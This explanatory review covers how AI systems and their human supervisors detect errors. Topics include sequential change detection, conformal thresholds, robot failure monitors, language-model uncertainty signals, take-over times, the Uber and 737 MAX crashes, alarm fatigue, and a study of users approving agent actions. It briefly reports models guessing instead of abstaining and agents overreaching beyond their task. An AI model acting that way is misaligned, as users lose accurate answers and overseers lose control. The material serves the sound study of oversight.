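A noisy measure makes each observation less informative. Suppose an automatic judge catches 80% of wrong answers but also flags 5% of correct ones. When the true error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the share of flagged answers rises only from 5.75% to 6.5%, because most flagged answers are correct in both cases. *D* falls to 0.0005, and the delay grows from 3,500 requests to about 28,000. False flags cause most of the added delay, so reducing them would help more than catching the 20% of errors that the judge misses.

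Itkin measured this kind of loss in detectors that look for the start of a hallucination (a passage that a language model makes up) while the model is still writing. In theory, the measurements available for each token (a word or part of a word) allowed a delay of 1.3 tokens, with one false alarm per 100 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens for the hallucinations they caught, but they caught fewer than a third at the onset. The delay was 56 to 66 tokens when the missed hallucinations were included. Much of the gap arose because the detectors' learned score captured only about 22% of the information in the measurements, and recalibrating the score could not recover the rest.

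It also matters whether engineers count false alarms per token or per text. The texts in Itkin's data had about 120 tokens each, so at a rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens, a typical text without any hallucination would set off about one alarm. Limiting false alarms to one text in a hundred would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens.

### When the form of the change is unknown

CUSUM compares the normal error rate with an assumed faulty one, but operators don't know beforehand how bad a fault will be. A CUSUM designed for 2% still detects a jump to 11%, though it takes about 205 requests instead of the 82 it would take if designed for 11%. If the error rate stays below about 1.44%, however, correct answers subtract more from *W* on average than wrong ones add, so a lasting rise to 1.4% may go unnoticed for a very long time.

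Lorden used the past observations to estimate the bad rate that fits them best, and computed the score from that estimate. As false alarms become rarer, detection becomes as fast as if the operators had known the rate. The method requires more memory and computation, so later versions use only a window of recent observations. They still assume a particular family of distributions, which is hard to justify for traffic as varied as a language model's.

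E-detectors need weaker assumptions. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define one as a score *M* that is never negative and whose expected value under normal behaviour, whenever someone stops the process, is at most the expected number of observations so far. If the alarm sounds when *M* reaches *G*, and τ is the number of observations until then, it follows that

$$G \le \mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau].$$

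The mean time to a false alarm is therefore at least *G*. The observations don't have to be independent or follow a known type of distribution.

One way to build such a score is to place an imaginary bet of one unit against normal behaviour at every observation, let each bet run, and add up their current values. While behaviour is normal, no bet gains value on average, so the total grows by an average of at most one unit per observation. After a change, the bets tend to gain value and the total rises quickly.

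Shin and colleagues tried this on the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They assumed only that no game would be decided by more than 80 points and that the team's average points difference started at −1 or worse. They looked for a rise above +1, with at least 1,000 games between false alarms on average. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

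Engineers who can't describe normal behaviour even this loosely can use a conformal test martingale. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) explains the method as a series of bets on how each new observation will rank among all those seen so far, for instance by how unusual it looks. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and no bet can win on average. If unusual observations become more common, high ranks do too, and bets on them win on average.

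The drawback is slower detection, because a bet that started on the first day loses capital during a long normal period and has to win it back after the change. CUSUM's reset avoids this problem. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, proved that the delay can grow in proportion to the length of the normal period. In existing versions with restarts, the delay can grow with the square root of *G*. For *G* = 1,000,000, the square root is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14.

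One version starts new bets at every observation and learns from the data how to place them. Its detection delay approaches ln(*G*)/*D* without any prior knowledge of normal or bad behaviour. In one simulation, restarting the bets made detection about 350 times faster when the change came at the latest time tested. The theory assumes independent observations and a long record from before the change. Without that record, the method adapts to the bad behaviour and treats it as normal.

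Conversations with a language model often violate that last assumption, because each message depends on the earlier ones. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests monitoring how each observation relates to earlier ones. It adds that after an alarm, operators may have to suspend the old calibration guarantees and establish new ones.

### Late and missing labels

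The most useful thing for these methods to measure is whether each answer was right, a verdict that machine-learning engineers call a label. If labels arrive 30 days late, a change that takes five minutes of traffic to detect will go unnoticed for 30 days and five minutes. At a million requests a day, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% would add about 300,000 wrong answers in that time.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the interval between a prediction and its confirmed outcome, or label, the blind period. Banks learn of card fraud days or weeks later, when customers report payments they did not make, and clinical outcomes can take months or years. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation, based on mental-health data, of an alarm that sounds when a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are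 right, drops by more than 5%. The alarm sounded soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, but with realistic delays of months to years it did not sound before the simulation ended.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that corrective action can prevent labels from ever arriving. For example, a bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never find out whether it was fraudulent. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes random audits, which sample all cases fairly, from audits that depend on the model's output. If reviewers choose cases because the model is unsure about them, they will miss its confident mistakes unless they also check some cases at random.

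During the blind period, operators can watch the inputs instead, on the theory that unfamiliar inputs lead to errors. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions with simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The monitor detected every change that altered the inputs but none that altered only their relation to fraud, which no method using the inputs alone could have detected. Fraudsters try to produce this kind of change by imitating legitimate payments. Input monitoring also raises alarms about harmless changes. In the mental-health simulation, occasional alerts appeared even before any decline and bore no relation to its size.

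Another approach estimates the error rate from the model's own behaviour. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a test that checks only for changes that increase errors and controls the false alarm rate. But Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) write in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that methods without any labels rely on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check. A calibrated model is right, for example, on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Solozobov notes that calibration deteriorates when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, so these estimates tend to be too optimistic just when operators need them.

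Zhang and colleagues' monitor combines a few true labels with many produced by a second model. In their experiments, it received one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. The monitor uses the true labels to estimate and subtract the second model's bias, so a poor second model can delay the alarm but cannot invalidate the limit on false alarms.

In a test with image recognition, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760 and a method using only true labels at about step 800, while a method without labels raised no alarm in the period tested. In a test with a language model, harder questions began at step 200 and the error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using true labels alone. Part of this delay arises because the measure is an average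 over all steps since the start, so earlier good results dilute later bad ones. The delay also depended on the quality of the second model, with the alarm coming on average at step 509 for the weakest one tested and at step 450 for the strongest.

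## How can a system warn that it is unsure before it acts?

Statistical alarms work by counting errors, so some harm always occurs before the warning. A system can avoid that harm if it recognises a doubtful case before acting on it, which makes its detection latency *L* effectively negative.

Suppose a robot carrying a tray of glasses needs 3 seconds to set it down (*R* = 3), and the glasses break 1 second after the tray begins to slip (*T* = 1). Even a detector that notices the slip instantly (*L* = 0) can't save the glasses, because 0 + 3 is more than 1. A warning 4 seconds before the slip makes *L* = −4, which gives the robot enough time to set the tray down. The interval between a warning and the failure it predicts is called the lead time.

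### Calibration, abstention and deferral

An early warning usually starts from an estimate of how likely the next action is to be right. For a calibrated estimate,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

If a model gives 200 answers with 90% confidence and only 150 of them are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Calibration is measured over a group of cases, so a model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated within parts of the group. For example, it could be right on 97% of its 90%-confidence answers in English and 62% of those in other languages. If four-fifths of these answers are in English, the overall accuracy is 90%, and checking only that figure would not reveal the problem.

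Abstention, or selective prediction, means answering only when confidence is above a threshold. Its two measures are coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold reduces coverage and, if more confident answers are more likely to be correct, also reduces selective risk. Deferral also passes the uncertain cases to another decision-maker, usually a person.

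A system can also check for unfamiliar inputs, a method researchers call out-of-distribution detection. A monitor compares new inputs with those from training or from past successes and flags any that look different. This works even when the model's own confidence is misleading, but it also flags many harmless inputs.

### When to act, ask or stop

Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong and *C* the cost if it is. Asking a person costs *A*, and the person misses a share *m* of the errors. Leaving the task undone costs *S*. The expected costs are

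$$\text{act: } pC, \qquad \text{ask: } A + mpC, \qquad \text{stop: } S,$$

and the system should take the cheapest option.

Suppose an AI agent is about to pay an invoice. A wrong payment costs $500 on average. Asking a clerk to check costs $5 and misses 10% of errors, and stopping, which leaves the invoice unpaid, costs $40. If the payment has a 3% chance of being wrong, the expected cost is $15 for paying, $6.50 for asking and $40 for stopping, so the agent should ask. The first row below gives the full rule, and the other rows change one number each.

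| Situation | Pay without asking | Ask the clerk | Leave unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | *p* below 1.1% | 1.1% to 70% | above 70% |
| The clerk misses half the errors | below 2% | 2% to 14% | above 14% |
| The company can recover most wrong payments, so one costs only $20 | below 28% | above 28% | never |

Suppose an agent can make a payment, stop it, or ask a clerk to check it. If the clerk is careless, asking is less useful, so the agent should more often pay or stop without asking. If the company can undo most payments, the agent can pay without asking even when it is much less sure that the payment is correct. Better rollback therefore also reduces the need for early warnings.

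The rule depends on the agent's risk estimates being well calibrated. If the agent estimates the risk at 1% when it is really 5%, it will pay without asking, at an expected cost of $25, when asking would have cost $7.50.

An agent also needs to tell risky cases from safe ones, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose 3% of all invoices are wrong and the agent reports a 3% risk for every one. It is calibrated, but it will ask about every invoice, at $6.50 each. Now suppose it can separate the 90% of invoices that have a 0.5% risk from the 10% that have a 25.5% risk. It pays the first group and asks about the second, and the average cost falls to about $4 per invoice.

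### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Many uncertainty scores aren't probabilities. A robot's monitor might output 7.3, and nobody can say in advance whether that is high. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can turn such a score into an alarm with a known limit on false alarms, using only past successes. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Collect 99 successful runs under the conditions in which the system will work.
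2. Record the highest uncertainty score in each run.
3. Sort the 99 numbers and take the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. In a new run, raise a warning as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

Consider a new run from the same conditions that is going to succeed. Its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. In general, with *n* successful runs and a limit of α on false alarms, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

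$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The argument holds however the scores are distributed, but a limit of 1% requires at least 99 runs. With ten runs, the strictest possible limit is one in eleven.

The 5% is also an average over the sets of 99 runs that engineers might collect. In about one set in twenty, the threshold would be low enough to cause false alarms in more than 9% of successful runs.

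Taking the highest score of each run matters because a long run offers many chances for a false alarm. If engineers instead allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps were independent, a successful run of 50 steps would set off a warning about 39% of the time.

A constant threshold can be too crude when scores rise and fall regularly, for example each time a robot grips something. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead sets the threshold at each moment by adding a margin to the average score of successful runs at that moment. This makes sense when runs follow roughly the same timetable. The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) keeps a constant threshold because some of its tasks, such as one with a drawer, vary greatly in length.

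The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that gave each run a random score would satisfy it but catch only 5% of the failures. To bound missed failures in the same way, engineers would need a representative set of failures, which can be dangerous or impossible to produce.

It also fails when conditions change. If new lighting in a factory makes every image look unusual, successful runs will score higher than earlier successful runs did, and false alarms will exceed 5%.

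Engineers can limit errors as well as false alarms if they have examples labelled with the right answer. Ren and colleagues' KnowNo (2023), a system for robots that plan with a language model, used such examples to decide when to ask for help. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the table. The model scores several possible next steps, and the system keeps those that pass a threshold set from the labelled examples by conformal prediction. If one step remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks. The remaining steps include a right one at least as often as the user specified, provided that new situations resemble the examples.

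### Predicting robot failures

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tried conformal thresholds on robots that had learned by imitating demonstrations, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. The five tasks included stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. At regular intervals, the robot's control network generates a short sequence of movements from the camera image. Each time, the researchers' monitor, FIPER, calculates two scores.

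One score measures how unfamiliar an image is. A network with fixed random weights takes the control network's encoding of the image and outputs a list of numbers. A second network has been trained to reproduce those numbers for images from successful runs. The score is the gap between the two networks' outputs, which is larger for unfamiliar images.

The other score is entropy, which measures how scattered the robot's possible movements are. FIPER calculates it from many movement sequences that the control network generates for the same image. A robot can often pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and variance, though simpler, is high in such cases even if both plans are sound. Entropy stays fairly low as long as the plans form a few tight clusters.

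FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window of recent steps. It raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds, because a robot can often cope with a strange image or a moment of indecision.

Römer and colleagues trained and calibrated the monitor on 50 successful runs of each simulated task and 10 of each real task. They also changed the objects and starting positions in some runs to provoke failures. In the results below, "false alarms" means the share of successful runs that the monitor flagged, and the last column gives the average time of correct alarms as a share of the maximum run length.

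| Rule for the alarm | Failures caught | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores, separate threshold for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores, conformal band over the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores, constant conformal threshold | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either score, constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The first row is the paper's headline result, but the guarantee on false alarms doesn't apply to it, because its threshold controls false alarms at each moment separately and not over the whole run. The guarantee does apply to the monitors in the second and third rows, which caught far fewer failures and warned later.

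Even their false alarm rates, 16% and 13%, exceeded the researchers' limits of 1% to 10%. A likely reason is that the researchers deliberately changed the tasks, while the guarantee assumes unchanged conditions. They also used the same runs for training and calibration, although the proof strictly requires separate runs, and ten runs are too few to guarantee most of those limits.

How useful these alarms are depends on how often the robot fails. If one run in ten fails, the monitor in the first row would raise 406 alarms in 1,000 runs, and 91 of them, or 22%, would be correct. The monitor in the second row would raise 216, and a third of them would be correct.

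FIPER still did better than the earlier methods in the comparison. One of these was the consistency check from Agia and colleagues' Sentinel (2024), which tests whether a robot's latest plan agrees with the overlapping part of its previous one. Römer and colleagues did not test Sentinel's other part, a vision-language model that detects lack of progress. The consistency check had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged) of 68%, compared with 78% for FIPER. Its alarms came at 42% of the maximum run length, compared with 30% for FIPER. An older method that looks only for unfamiliar images flagged 76% of successful runs.

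Sentinel also added up its score from the start of the run. Römer and colleagues found that this can improve accuracy but delays alarms a lot. Failed runs tend to last longer than successful ones, so a running total will eventually pass the threshold just because time has passed. Such an alarm is often correct but too late to be of much use.

If a task can last up to 60 seconds, a detection time of 30% means the average alarm comes 18 seconds after the start. That is 7 seconds before the failure if the robot drops a block at 25 seconds, but 8 seconds after it if the robot drops the block at 10 seconds. Because the detection time alone does not give the lead time, *FailureSpot* (2026) compares the time of the alarm with the time the failure began.

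Average detection times also leave out the failures that a monitor never catches. Römer and colleagues calculate theirs this way, and so does *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026). A monitor that catches only obvious failures can therefore look fast, as Itkin's hallucination detectors did.

Much of the newer work concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. One model can perform many tasks, so retraining a monitor for each one would be impractical. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an action) from both successful and failed runs. The detector also worked on tasks outside its training data. The researchers concluded that the activations carry general information about whether a task is going well.

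Identifying what is going wrong is harder than detecting that something is. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested detectors that also classify the kind of failure. In the simulated tests that held out whole tasks, the best version identified the right kind 39% of the time on tasks from its training and 26% on new ones, where chance was 14%. On a real robot, it was right 57% of the time on familiar tasks. On new ones, the three versions were right between 13% and 22% of the time, and chance was 20%. A robot in a new setting may therefore receive a useful warning that doesn't indicate whether to stop, go back a step or try a different grip.

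Computing time also matters, since a slow monitor leaves less time to act on its warning. *VLA-FAIL* compared its detector with methods that draw 32 samples at a time. These methods were too slow to run live, so the researchers evaluated them on recordings.

*RESCUE* (2026) argues that engineers should judge a monitor's predictions together with the intervention they trigger. An early, correct alarm achieves nothing if the robot's fallback also fails. A false alarm may delay the robot by a few seconds if it pauses, or waste the whole run if it gives up.

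### Uncertainty signals in language models

A language model can be unsure of a fact, a line of code or the next step in a task. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) sorts the methods for measuring this uncertainty into three kinds, based on the model's probabilities, on repeated answers and on stated confidence. Probes of internal activations are a fourth kind.

Token probabilities require the least extra computation of any uncertainty signal, because the model already calculates them to choose each word. They are hard to interpret for whole sentences. A sentence of 20 tokens with a probability of 90% each has a total probability of only 12%, even if every word is correct. The model also divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, so a low figure may reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the fact.

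An engineer can estimate how unsure a model is by having it answer a question ten times and measuring how many of the answers agree in meaning. If nine answers give the same date, that date is more likely to be right than if the ten answers give six different dates. The check takes about ten times as much computing as a single answer and requires a way to judge which answers mean the same thing. An agent that takes actions, such as sending emails, has to compare several proposed actions before carrying one out.

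Stated confidence is a percentage that the model includes in its written output. It works even when users have no access to the model's internals, and anyone can read it. But the percentage is generated text, like the answer itself, so engineers need to check it against real outcomes before they use it to set a threshold.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict errors from the model's activations, much as SAFE does for robots. It adds little computing time, but it requires access to the activations and labelled examples, and it may lose accuracy on tasks unlike those in the examples.

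Researchers developed most of these methods for single questions, and it is unclear which works best during long tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of signal as an open problem, along with the shortage of detailed benchmarks and the difficulty of modelling how uncertainty changes as an agent interacts with its surroundings. *From Sequence to Structure* also describes the existing methods as inadequate for long tasks.

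Small risks add up over many steps. If each of 50 steps has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all are right is about 36%. An agent that asked for help only when a single step had more than a 5% chance of being wrong would never ask during such a task.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes another problem, in which an agent records the result of an uncertain step and then treats it as established fact in later steps. Suppose an agent has to refund a customer called Smith and finds two accounts with that name. It picks one with 60% confidence and writes the account number in its notes. The refund and the confirmation email it prepares next both look safe because they match the notes, but the final result still has at most a 60% chance of being right. A monitor that checks only the last step before the money leaves will probably measure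 high confidence. It therefore has to raise the warning when the agent chooses the account, or include that uncertainty in its confidence estimates for later steps.

### How often current models guess

A model can have a good uncertainty signal and still answer when it should abstain. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a company that compares AI models, tests this with factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is

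$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}.$$

This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which includes questions it abstained on or answered only in part. It differs from the share of all answers that are wrong.

The rate varies widely between current models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports the rate as 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in the benchmark's autumn results, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

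A low rate can come with fewer correct answers. The benchmark also includes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining the published figures gives approximate results for two of the models.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 59 | 5 | 37 |

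Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but about a quarter of its full answers are wrong, compared with roughly one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Carbon is better if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Claude Fable 5.1 would be better for a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers.

Scoring rules can encourage guessing for the same reason. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs nothing, a guess never hurts. The net score takes away a point for each wrong answer, so a guess with probability *p* of being right earns an average of

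$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

which is positive only if *p* is above 50%. Many real tasks call for a higher bar. If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 95% likely to be right.

Models can improve on this without becoming less knowledgeable. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Those figures come from an earlier set of questions, so they can't be compared directly with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate doesn't show why a model guesses. The model may have no usable signal that the answer is doubtful, or it may have one that its training never taught it to act on. A probe or a stricter threshold could help only in the second case.

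### Confident errors

Some errors come with no sign of uncertainty. Suppose a country changed its tax rate last month and a language model learned the old rate from thousands of documents. The model outputs the old rate with a token probability close to 100%, repeats it ten times out of ten and rates the answer as certain. A detector of unfamiliar inputs doesn't flag the question, because the question is familiar. A conformal threshold doesn't help either, because the score looks like those from successful runs.

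Lowering the threshold enough to catch such cases would flag nearly everything. When Römer and colleagues let either score set off their monitor's alarm and gave each moment its own threshold, the monitor caught practically every failure but also flagged 95% of the successful runs.

The usual answer is to give a system checks that don't depend on its own confidence. For example, it can look up the tax rate in an official table, run code against tests, or compare an invoice with the original order.

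For the agent that pays invoices, such a check saves more money than asking the clerk more often. Of 1,000 invoices, the agent pays 900 without asking, and about 4.5 of these are wrong, which costs $2,250 in total. Sending all 900 to the clerk would cost $4,500 and prevent about $2,025 of the loss. An automatic comparison with the original orders that cost 50 cents per invoice and caught 80% of the errors would cost $450 and prevent $1,800 of the loss.

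The benefit of a second check depends on how independent it is of the first. Two checks that each miss 20% of errors for unrelated reasons together miss only 4%, but they still miss 20% if they both miss the same errors. A second language model that learned from the same outdated documents is likely to approve an old tax rate, so a current official table is a much better check.

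## Can human supervisors notice an error and respond in time?

An AI agent that asks a clerk to check a doubtful payment relies on the clerk to catch any error. The share of errors the clerk misses changes with how long the clerk has been watching, how often the system has been right before and how many other alerts have come in that day. The cost rule for asking treats this share as fixed.

### Vigilance and over-reliance

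In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer move in steps round a blank clock face for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour, although the task had not changed. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

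A supervisor who checks an automated system closely for months and finds nothing wrong learns that checking achieves nothing, and starts to attend to something else. Researchers call this automation complacency. Making the system more reliable can worsen it, because a supervisor stays alert when the system fails once in 100 trips but may never have seen a failure when it fails once in 50,000.

### How long drivers need to take back control

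The best measurements of human response come from cars that drive themselves part of the time. Take-over time is the time from a warning, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average take-over times from 129 studies. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The car in the earlier braking example had half a second to spare, less than the shortest of these averages.

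Comparisons within studies show what makes drivers slower or faster. The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each.

| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Having had their eyes closed | +1.19 s |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| Receiving a warning instead of none | −0.58 s |
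| Taking over for the second time in the experiment | −1.00 s |
| Hearing the warning instead of only seeing it | −1.41 s |

Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available, so part of a slow response is choice and not inability.

The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much the averages differ between experiments, and individual drivers vary more. In the 14 studies that reported both a mean and a median, the mean was 1.123 times the median, which suggests that some drivers respond much more slowly than most. If individual times follow a lognormal distribution with that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds, half of all drivers take over within 2.4 seconds, but one in 20 needs more than 5.3 seconds and one in 100 more than 7.4. At 20 m/s, a car travels 54 metres in 2.72 seconds and almost 150 metres in 7.4 seconds. Two earlier reviews reached similar limits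 using other methods. One judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other considered 10 seconds adequate.

Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that collisions are outliers in the distribution, and that the analysis measured how soon people took over, not how well they then drove. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Drivers also received a warning in 486 of the 520 cases, so the figures mostly describe the response to an alert and are much less informative about how long a person takes to notice an error without one.

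### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator, whose job was to watch the road and intervene.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
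| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds the object partly in the car's path and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down until about 1 second before impact |
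| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the pedestrian's previous positions. It therefore kept treating her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. Its detection latency was 4.4 seconds, counting from the first wrong classification.

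Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay that followed because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second, which left her 0.2 seconds before impact. An alert at the start would have given her only 1.2 seconds. If the software's permitted braking could not prevent a collision, it slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could to soften the crash.

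Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, because it and Uber's driving system could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's braking would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact. The car would have missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

Uber's operator had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control 3 seconds after the system announced that it was disengaging, which is close to the average in the driving experiments. She could respond to an alert at a normal speed, but Uber relied on her to notice hazards without one, on a route its cars had driven about 50,000 times. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.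 It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its cars and rarely checking what the remaining one did.

### The 737 MAX and the four-second assumption

Airline pilots are highly trained and were not distracted in this way, yet the designers of the Boeing 737 MAX also misjudged how quickly they would respond. The aircraft had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. A faulty sensor could set it off at the wrong moment. Guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, allowed pilots one second to recognise such a failure and three seconds to react, as BNN Bloomberg's *How a dumbed down calculation helped Boeing certify 737 Max jet* explains. MCAS moved the stabilizer, a control surface on the tail, by 0.27 degrees per second. According to the calculation that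 Bellamy (2019) quotes, the stabilizer would therefore move

$$0.27 \times 4 \approx 1.1 \text{ degrees}$$

before the pilot responded, which should be easy to correct.

MCAS first moved the stabilizer for 10 seconds on the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, and for 9 seconds on the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In 10 seconds, MCAS could move the stabilizer 2.7 degrees, and it could start again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few movements.

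When Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, it made the stabilizer move without simulating the sensor failure behind it, according to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Pilots in the simulator saw only the effects of the stabilizer's movement: a cockpit wheel that turns with it, a heavier control column and a falling nose. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots had to work out which of several simultaneous alerts mattered. Even in a simulator, one Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic", according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

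The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by an international panel of regulators, found no studies that supported the four-second guidance. It cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected an emergency. It also warned that automation can mask a failure and so delay its recognition. Indonesian investigators noted, in findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong.

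Recognising the fault was not enough to recover from it. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches that cut power to the stabilizer motor and, judging by the flight data, used them. This kept the error from getting worse, but the nose was already too far down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, they apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

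### Why people ignore alarms

A designer might respond to these accidents by adding more alerts. Whether that helps depends on how rare real errors are. Suppose one in 10,000 of an AI agent's actions is harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. The probability that an alert is real is

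$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.94\%,$$

or about one in 106. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time. At 30 seconds per alert, reading them all would take 84 hours, or almost an hour for each harmful action found.

A monitor that caught every harmful action would barely change this proportion, because nearly all the alerts come from harmless actions. To make half the alerts real, engineers would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%. They could also pass each alert to a second automatic check. If the second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 190 alerts would remain, 90 of them real. Raising the threshold for an uncertainty warning also reduces false alarms, but the system then misses more errors.

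Industrial plants limit the number of alarms as well. EEMUA's guide to alarm systems, Publication 191, treats about one alarm every ten minutes as an acceptable average for an operator in normal conditions. That is 144 a day, whereas the monitor in the example would produce about 1,000 for agents that take 100,000 actions a day. Alarms also arrive together when something goes wrong. Two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, according to HSE.

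Hospitals have a similar problem, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded the monitors in five intensive care units for a month and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*). Of the roughly 12,700 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. A nurse who hears hundreds of alarms in a shift has good reason to expect the next one to be false, and will be slower to reach the patient when it is real.

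### Approving an AI agent's actions

Many AI agents ask the user before they send, buy or delete something. If the user judges correctly, this stops an error before it does harm. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well 113 people without a software background made these judgments. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, one left the decisions to an automatic reviewer, and one set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

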